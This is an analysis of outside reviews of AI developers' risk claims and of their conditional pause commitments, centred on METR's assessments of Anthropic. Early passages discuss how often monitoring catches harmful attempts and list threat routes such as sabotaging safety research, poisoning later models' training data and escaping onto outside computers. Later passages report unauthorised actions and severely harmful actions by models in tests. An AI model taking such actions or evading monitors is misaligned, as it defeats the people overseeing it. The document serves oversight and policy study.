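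Claim 5 relies on the idea that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would probably catch it at least once. If monitoring catches each attempt 10% of the time, independently, it would catch at least one of 20 attempts about 88% of the time. But if the model needed only one attempt, monitoring would catch it 10% of the time. Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice, because it discovered its first three break-ins only in a later search prompted by events at OpenAI.

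Claim 7 is the easiest to dispute without access. The eight routes include sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code, poisoning later models' training data and escaping onto outside computers. Mowshowitz argues that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident, including corruption of the training process, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A list built around intentional sabotage could miss such harm.

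### METR's review of the argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought a model with the goal of causing a catastrophe would probably have been unable to achieve it.

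The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the support for Claim 5.

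METR did a fairly light review, using only the internal version of the report, before it agreed on terms for deeper access. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on limited capabilities and warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in evaluations. Capabilities are easier for outsiders to test than goals, but a rating that depends on what a model can't do must be reconsidered for each more capable model. Anthropic has released several models since July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold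 for automated AI research.

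## Using reviews by outsiders who saw confidential evidence

METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the public can't see. In an inside-access review like that one, a developer gives an outside body access to staff or to non-public models or data. The reviewer can then test claims that nobody could test from a chat window or a system card. But readers can't inspect the evidence, so they have to judge the review largely by the terms on which the reviewer worked.

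### What to ask about the terms

Readers of a review should first check what the reviewer saw. A reviewer who read internal records can report what they contain but may not know whether they are accurate, while one who ran the model has evidence that depends less on the developer's account.

It also matters who chose the evidence. If the developer picked the documents, the reviewers may never learn that an unfavourable one exists. The review is more convincing if they could ask for specific items and report any refusals. Readers can get a rough idea of how much evidence the reviewers could have examined from how long the review took and how many people worked on it.

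Payment is an obvious concern, but a reviewer who takes no fee may still need the developer's goodwill to get access next time.

A developer with a veto over a review can suppress all of it, not just redact facts from it. A veto does the most damage when the developer can try several reviewers. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. One favourable review raises that to 90%. If the developer could hire three such reviewers and publish only a favourable result, the chance that at least one would approve a false claim is 27% (1 − 0.9³), assuming they make mistakes independently. A published favourable review would then raise the probability to only about 79%.

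Finally, readers should ask whether the reviewer is allowed to say that redactions mattered. If not, readers can't tell whether the redactions removed a few trade secrets or the report's main evidence.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Outsiders can't measure this on their own, because the models Anthropic keeps for internal use may already be helping to build the next ones.

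Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

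*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's review. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the review provides no evidence about that division.

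METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

While the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team broader, "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

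The November findings may not all rest on this kind of access. METR had begun work nine weeks before the announcement, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

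| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, and changing these can lower the estimate almost to no acceleration. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

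The benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that it has sped up by any particular factor. They also cover only well-specified tasks, and faster progress on those may not carry over to open-ended work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the old rate, it would be improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence of how much AI contributed to the acceleration. Employees can finish their own tasks much sooner and still wait just as long for a training run.

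Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump around the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the public models' scores taken alone. He thinks the unpublished scores of the internal models rule out that explanation.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. At the top of the assessment, METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk.

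A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This helps readers decide which findings to treat most cautiously. They can follow and dispute the benchmark analysis, but they have much less information for judging METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the details.

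Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since competitors would value a list of the methods that sped up one laboratory. The same reason applies to most of the evidence a sceptical reader would want to see.

The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the full text on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

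The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a good reason not to publish commercial information does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

Byrne's argument is strong because the risk Anthropic describes comes from competitors learning its methods. A confidential copy would let the committee, or experts it trusted, judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. But it would not show whether Anthropic gave METR complete data. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version.

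### Three other arrangements

METR ran a less intensive exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could redact facts about themselves but had no right to approve the final report.

The weakest term was that any company could leave without the public learning of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly acknowledges this and the pressure on the reviewer. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also held back some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it says it made some of its choices because it needed good relations with the companies. The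 absence of criticism of a company in the report therefore does not amount to a favourable finding.

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests are easier to interpret. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute switched off the provider's cyber safeguards and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. The institute ran the tests itself, so this result depends little on Anthropic's account. The institute noted that the setup did not reflect commercial use, so the result doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

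Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic did not give the same institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September. Anthropic had previously given government testers early safeguards and models at several stages of development, and had changed its defences in response to their findings. A test after release can still find problems, but the developer can no longer fix them before launch.

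The refusal doesn't show that the model was dangerous. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which might explain the refusal, but Ticong points out that the institute tested Mythos 5 under the same restriction. Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with its predecessor. The institute had already tested the older model, so it would have been well placed to check for an improvement.

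This case also shows why a reader should ask which models a general statement covers. The minister Chris Elmore wrote in a written answer of 3 December, which appears in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". That can be true even if the institute doesn't test every leading model before deployment.

### Assurance levels

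In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly to the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
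- AAL-3 and AAL-4 allow the auditor to take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The paper predates all of these cases, so placing them on the scale takes some judgement:

| Case | In favour of a higher level | Against | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of research speed | Eleven weeks, interviews and extensive internal data | Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests | AAL-1, with elements of AAL-2 |
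| METR's four-company exercise | METR tested internal models and looked at company practices | Companies could withdraw silently | AAL-1, with elements of AAL-2 |
| UK institute's cyber tests | The institute ran its own tests | They covered only cyber tasks | AAL-1 |
| Mythos 5.1 before release | None | The institute had no access | No level |

Employee-like access could support a review at AAL-2, but the level also depends on what METR examines, whether it can check Anthropic's statements against other evidence, and how much of the company the review covers.

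None of these reviews could rule out a determined attempt to mislead the reviewer. Readers should therefore give a review much less weight if they suspect the developer of falsifying the records it was based on than if they mainly worry about wishful thinking inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding stays valid, and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. METR's estimate is for October 2026. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, the estimate will go out of date faster.

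### Whether such a review verifies a claim for the public

The best argument that it does comes from Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa reports that the public version described a marked speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of research. METR read the private version, which put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Without METR, no reader could have known that the public wording, though not exactly false, sounded more certain than the private wording.

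The opposing view is that the public has only swapped trust in Anthropic for trust in METR. Cotra (2026) argues much of this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, although she works at METR. She accepts that readers usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. She argues that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell a good investigation from a poor one, and a company could more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

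Her distinction between honesty and judgement applies to METR's findings. To accept METR's account of what the private risk report contained, a reader mostly has to trust METR's honesty, and Anthropic could have contradicted a false account. Accepting the estimate of "about twice as fast" also requires trust in METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team was not unanimous. For someone who has read only the public version, the claim that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled is therefore consistent with the evidence but unconfirmed.

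METR accepts that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. That gives it a reason to be lenient, so disclosing the extent of the redactions makes its account more credible.

Agreement from people who have read only the public version adds little. Writing about the assessment in November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that she did not work on it or see the unredacted text, so her support for its conclusions is not a second check. Anthropic's agreement is better informed, but Anthropic is the company under review.

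A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's conclusion, especially if it reached its own before seeing METR's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but neither has published a second estimate of research speed. Brundage and colleagues propose a more permanent solution, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Such a body could read the confidential evidence behind a sample of reviews and report how often it agreed with the reviewers, which would give the public a better basis for trusting reviews it can't check.

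## Checking a promised pause before its condition is met

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. Promises that depend on such a condition (the trigger) are counterfactual commitments, which researchers also call if-then commitments.

Until the condition is met, a developer that would pause can behave exactly like one that wouldn't, because neither has a reason to pause yet. Nobody can say yet whether either has kept or broken its promise. But outsiders can check whether the promise is specific enough that some action would count as breaking it, and whether the developer is preparing to keep it.

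The check starts with writing out the promise, in the developer's own words, under seven headings:

1. *Trigger*: the event or measurement that makes the promise due.
2. *Measurer*: whoever finds out how close the trigger is.
3. *Action*: what the developer will do, and to which models.
4. *Deadline*: how soon it must act.
5. *Decision-maker*: whoever can declare that the trigger has occurred.
6. *Exceptions*: circumstances that cancel the promise, such as a rival going ahead.
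7. *Penalty*: what the developer loses if it doesn't act.

The checker should write "none" under any heading the developer's text doesn't address, because a gap can make a promise very hard to break. Without a deadline, for instance, the developer can always reply that it is still working on it.

The checker then looks at whether each entry is public, whether the developer publishes measurements of how close it is to the trigger, whether it has prepared to pause, and whether it weakened the promise's wording as the trigger approached.

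A lack of visible preparations is stronger evidence that a developer won't pause than their presence is that it will. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer would pause. Suppose also that 90% of developers that would pause make visible preparations, and that 40% of those that wouldn't pause also make them, perhaps for show. Seeing preparations raises the reader's estimate to 69% (0.45/0.65), while seeing none lowers it to 14% (0.05/0.35). These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a developer can easily draw up a plan it doesn't intend to use, and one without a plan would struggle to pause even if it wanted to.

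### Pause promises at three developers

Anthropic's promise to pause is in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's is in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind addresses pauses in its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | A model reaches the "Critical" level of capability | A model may pose risks that the available safeguards can't handle |
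| Action | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | "halt further development" | A response plan that "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold |
| What ends or cancels it | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

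In all three cases, the developer measures the trigger and decides whether it has occurred. None of the three sets a date for acting or a penalty for failing to act.

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" has the firmest wording, but the company can end the halt by writing the missing standard. It also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. One sign that AI self-improvement has reached the Critical level is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders can compare release dates, but a "generation" has no fixed size. Google DeepMind's promise is almost impossible to break, because it says only that a response plan "may involve" a hold, so a plan without one also complies.

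The trigger for Anthropic's promised pause includes an exception for rivals. Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does. Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind with weak safeguards, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which scenario it is in. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

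### What happened to earlier promises

The earlier promises were firmer. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development" or add other protocols. By February 2025, it had changed "would" to "may".

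Anthropic dropped its general promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and tied delays to what competitors do. The old policy wasn't quite unconditional, since a footnote from October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* argues that the change was massive because the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional. Even with the footnote, making an exception for competitors the main rule was a large change.

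Anthropic also publishes a changelog, so outsiders can trace smaller revisions. In October 2024, the company stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stricter standards and made it a "checkpoint" that leads to further evaluation. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't call for protection against such people, and that may be right. But because Anthropic changed the standard before activating it, outsiders can't tell whether the old wording would have required a pause.

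### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best test case so far, because the company has said publicly that it crossed it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if "we determine" either of two things. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

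- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

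In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The factor of 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's private risk report would give about a 76-fold gain (9^1.97) in this example. METR's estimates of the pace varied too widely with the method for anyone to reliably tell 1.97 from 2.

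Anthropic had revised the test shortly before applying it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the wording of the threshold |
| 15 July | The date whose models and risks the next risk report describes |
| August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up progress by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its first share-sale filing warns that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
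| 2 November | An amended filing says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | A second amendment says Anthropic has met it |

The July revision excluded the case in which AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half the pace. AI would then be doubling the rate compared with a world without it, but the rate wouldn't be rising. Anthropic decided not to count this because such a trend might continue without accelerating. Narrowing the trigger one week before a measurement deserves suspicion, but it probably made no difference, since METR later found that the pace had risen. Anthropic also published its reason and admitted that the threshold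 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Whether the August statement was true

Anthropic held in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR had already criticised the corresponding part of the previous report, from February, writing in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

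In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might well have crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The August statement is therefore consistent with the evidence, but only just. The day after METR published its review, Cotra compared the policy's wording with METR's findings for October and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

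Even proof that the pace had doubled by July would not have shown that Anthropic broke its promise. Because of the words "if we determine", the promise takes effect only once Anthropic itself judges that the condition has been met. An outside measurement can embarrass the company into making that judgement, but can't replace it.

Outsiders could at least see the condition getting closer to being met. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, a card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7, and METR estimated about 1.9. These estimates don't all use the same models, so the rise between them shows only roughly how fast the pace was changing. Outsiders get no such warning from a developer that doesn't publish these figures.

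### From "may imminently meet" to met

The most important news came in legal filings. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who watched only those pages would have missed the news.

In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had happened before and said that no current model had crossed the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic had removed the statement about current models and wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict the Mythos 5.2 card, because the card assesses one model and the filing assesses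 where the company's research is going.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores describe research a company has already finished. If it takes six months of results to recognise that the pace has doubled, the company will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and any safeguards tied to the threshold will take effect late.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. METR was not allowed to publish what it learned about Anthropic's forecasts, and Zinner notes that the filing gives no size or date for the expected acceleration and doesn't identify the future models. The filing lets the public confirm that Anthropic made the determination, but not that the determination was correct or that Anthropic made it as soon as it had grounds to.

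### What crossing the threshold required

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. At this threshold, the policy lists the company's own plans, alongside stricter measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, cites the Financial Times as saying that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, which some readers will have taken to mean that the company was slowing down.

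| Anthropic's plan at the threshold | What the public could see by early December | What it couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "moonshot" research projects on security | Anthropic's announcement in April that it had launched them | Whether it has completed any |
| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | A description of its monitoring in the August risk report | How much of the work the logs cover |
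| Assess its models' alignment systematically | Published assessments of several models | Much of the underlying evidence |
| Find jailbreaks better than its bug-bounty participants do | A notice that it reached a related goal on 6 October | The full comparison |
| Publish risk reports on all of this, with outside review | METR's reviews of the August report | The next report, due by about mid-February 2027 |

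The completed goal in the notice about jailbreaks is narrower than the plan it belongs to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company compared with its bug bounties between April and September. The comparison covered the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, whereas the policy refers to deployment safeguards in general. Anthropic finished almost three months before its target date, which is evidence of preparation, but the company both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

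The security projects have a similar gap. Anthropic counted its goal of launching them as achieved and replaced it with more detailed goals, but the plan at the threshold is to complete the projects.

It is also unclear which of Anthropic's firmer promises now apply. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. But in November Anthropic based its determination on future models and the overall pace, so it could hold that it has met the threshold while none of its existing models is highly capable. Outside review would then not yet be required, although the list of plans includes one anyway.

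The promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which seems to fit a determination about future models. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close. A week after the filing, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own framework. That level is lower than Anthropic's threshold, but the announcement makes such evidence hard to find. The condition for the delay has probably not been met, and Anthropic wrote in the filing only that it was "evaluating the implications".

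### Pledges with dates

A promise with a date is much easier to check. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no deadlines. They agreed on dates in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Pledge | What would show that a company had missed it |
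|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | It can't name one, or the contract has a later date |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | No announcement |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Staff or company records, which outsiders rarely see |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Internal documents, or a statement from the auditor |
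| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to hold" a board committee meeting to review compliance | Almost nothing, since a company can aim for a meeting and not hold it |

On 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. A company that cannot name one has missed the deadline. The journalist doesn't have to estimate a rate of progress or interpret the word "determine".

But an easily checked pledge may not be worth much. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor very little access, and still keep its pledge. When checkers ask for the auditor's name, they should therefore also ask about scope, access and publication, as they would for any inside-access review.

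### Why the cost of breaking a promise matters

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person who will later prefer to break a promise can make it credible only by arranging to lose something if they break it. He gave the example of a company's "right" to be sued. A company that couldn't be sued for breaking its agreements would have trouble finding anyone to lend to it or sign a contract with it.

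Applied to a pause, and leaving aside the developer's own convictions, the condition is roughly

cost of pausing < chance that outsiders discover a breach × loss if they do

Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer $1 billion, and outsiders would have a 50% chance of finding out if the developer broke its promise to pause. Keeping the promise would be in the developer's interest only if the loss from discovery exceeded $2 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so nearly all of that loss would have to come from customers, staff, investors or new regulation.

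A developer may also have the most to lose from pausing just when its promise comes due. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems improve their successors, and reports that the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that reading is right, a pause at the research threshold would interrupt the work that investors are paying for.

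Some parts of Anthropic's policy make a breach more likely to be discovered. At least 200 employees receive each final risk report unredacted, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not how good the results were. These measures do little to increase what Anthropic would lose if someone discovered a breach. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point about outside testers in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She said testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix what the testers find.

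A developer could make its promise more believable to outsiders by letting an independent body declare that the trigger had occurred, or by depositing a large sum that it would forfeit if that body found it had failed to pause. None of the three frameworks includes either measure.

Schelling also suggested dividing a large exchange into small steps, so that each side can test the other's good faith with little at stake. The White House deadlines could serve this purpose. If a company fails to hire an auditor by the agreed date, outsiders have a good reason to doubt that it would stop a training run. Meeting the deadline is much weaker evidence that it would stop, because a company gives up far less by hiring an auditor than by pausing.

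### The case for flexible promises

Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that no single company controls the overall risk. It argues that if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Keeping an unconditional promise to pause could then make the world less safe.

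Thresholds can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed certain signs that it could replicate itself, but the company later concluded that those abilities didn't justify the safeguards. It also used to reassess its models after every three months of accumulated improvements, and found that this schedule made teams test often instead of thoroughly. If Anthropic could never have revised its policy, it would have had to keep both rules.

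The argument about mistakes is strong, but the argument about rivals is weaker because every developer in a close race can make it about the others. If each cancels its promise because the rest might not keep theirs, the promises restrain nobody. Conditional promises can work if each company can see that the others are keeping theirs, and Anthropic's second scenario depends on that kind of evidence. A flexible promise is therefore worth more when outsiders can check the safeguards of all the leading developers.

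Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", so a weaker threshold could take effect on the day the public learns of it. If changes that loosened a promise took effect only after 90 days, and didn't apply to models already in training, a developer could still fix a bad threshold but couldn't easily loosen one just before crossing it.

Anthropic may revise the policy again. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company said in the 2 November filing that it was considering a change to ensure that humans always stay in control of frontier model development. That would probably strengthen the policy, as long as the new text specifies what counts as control and who decides whether Anthropic has lost it.
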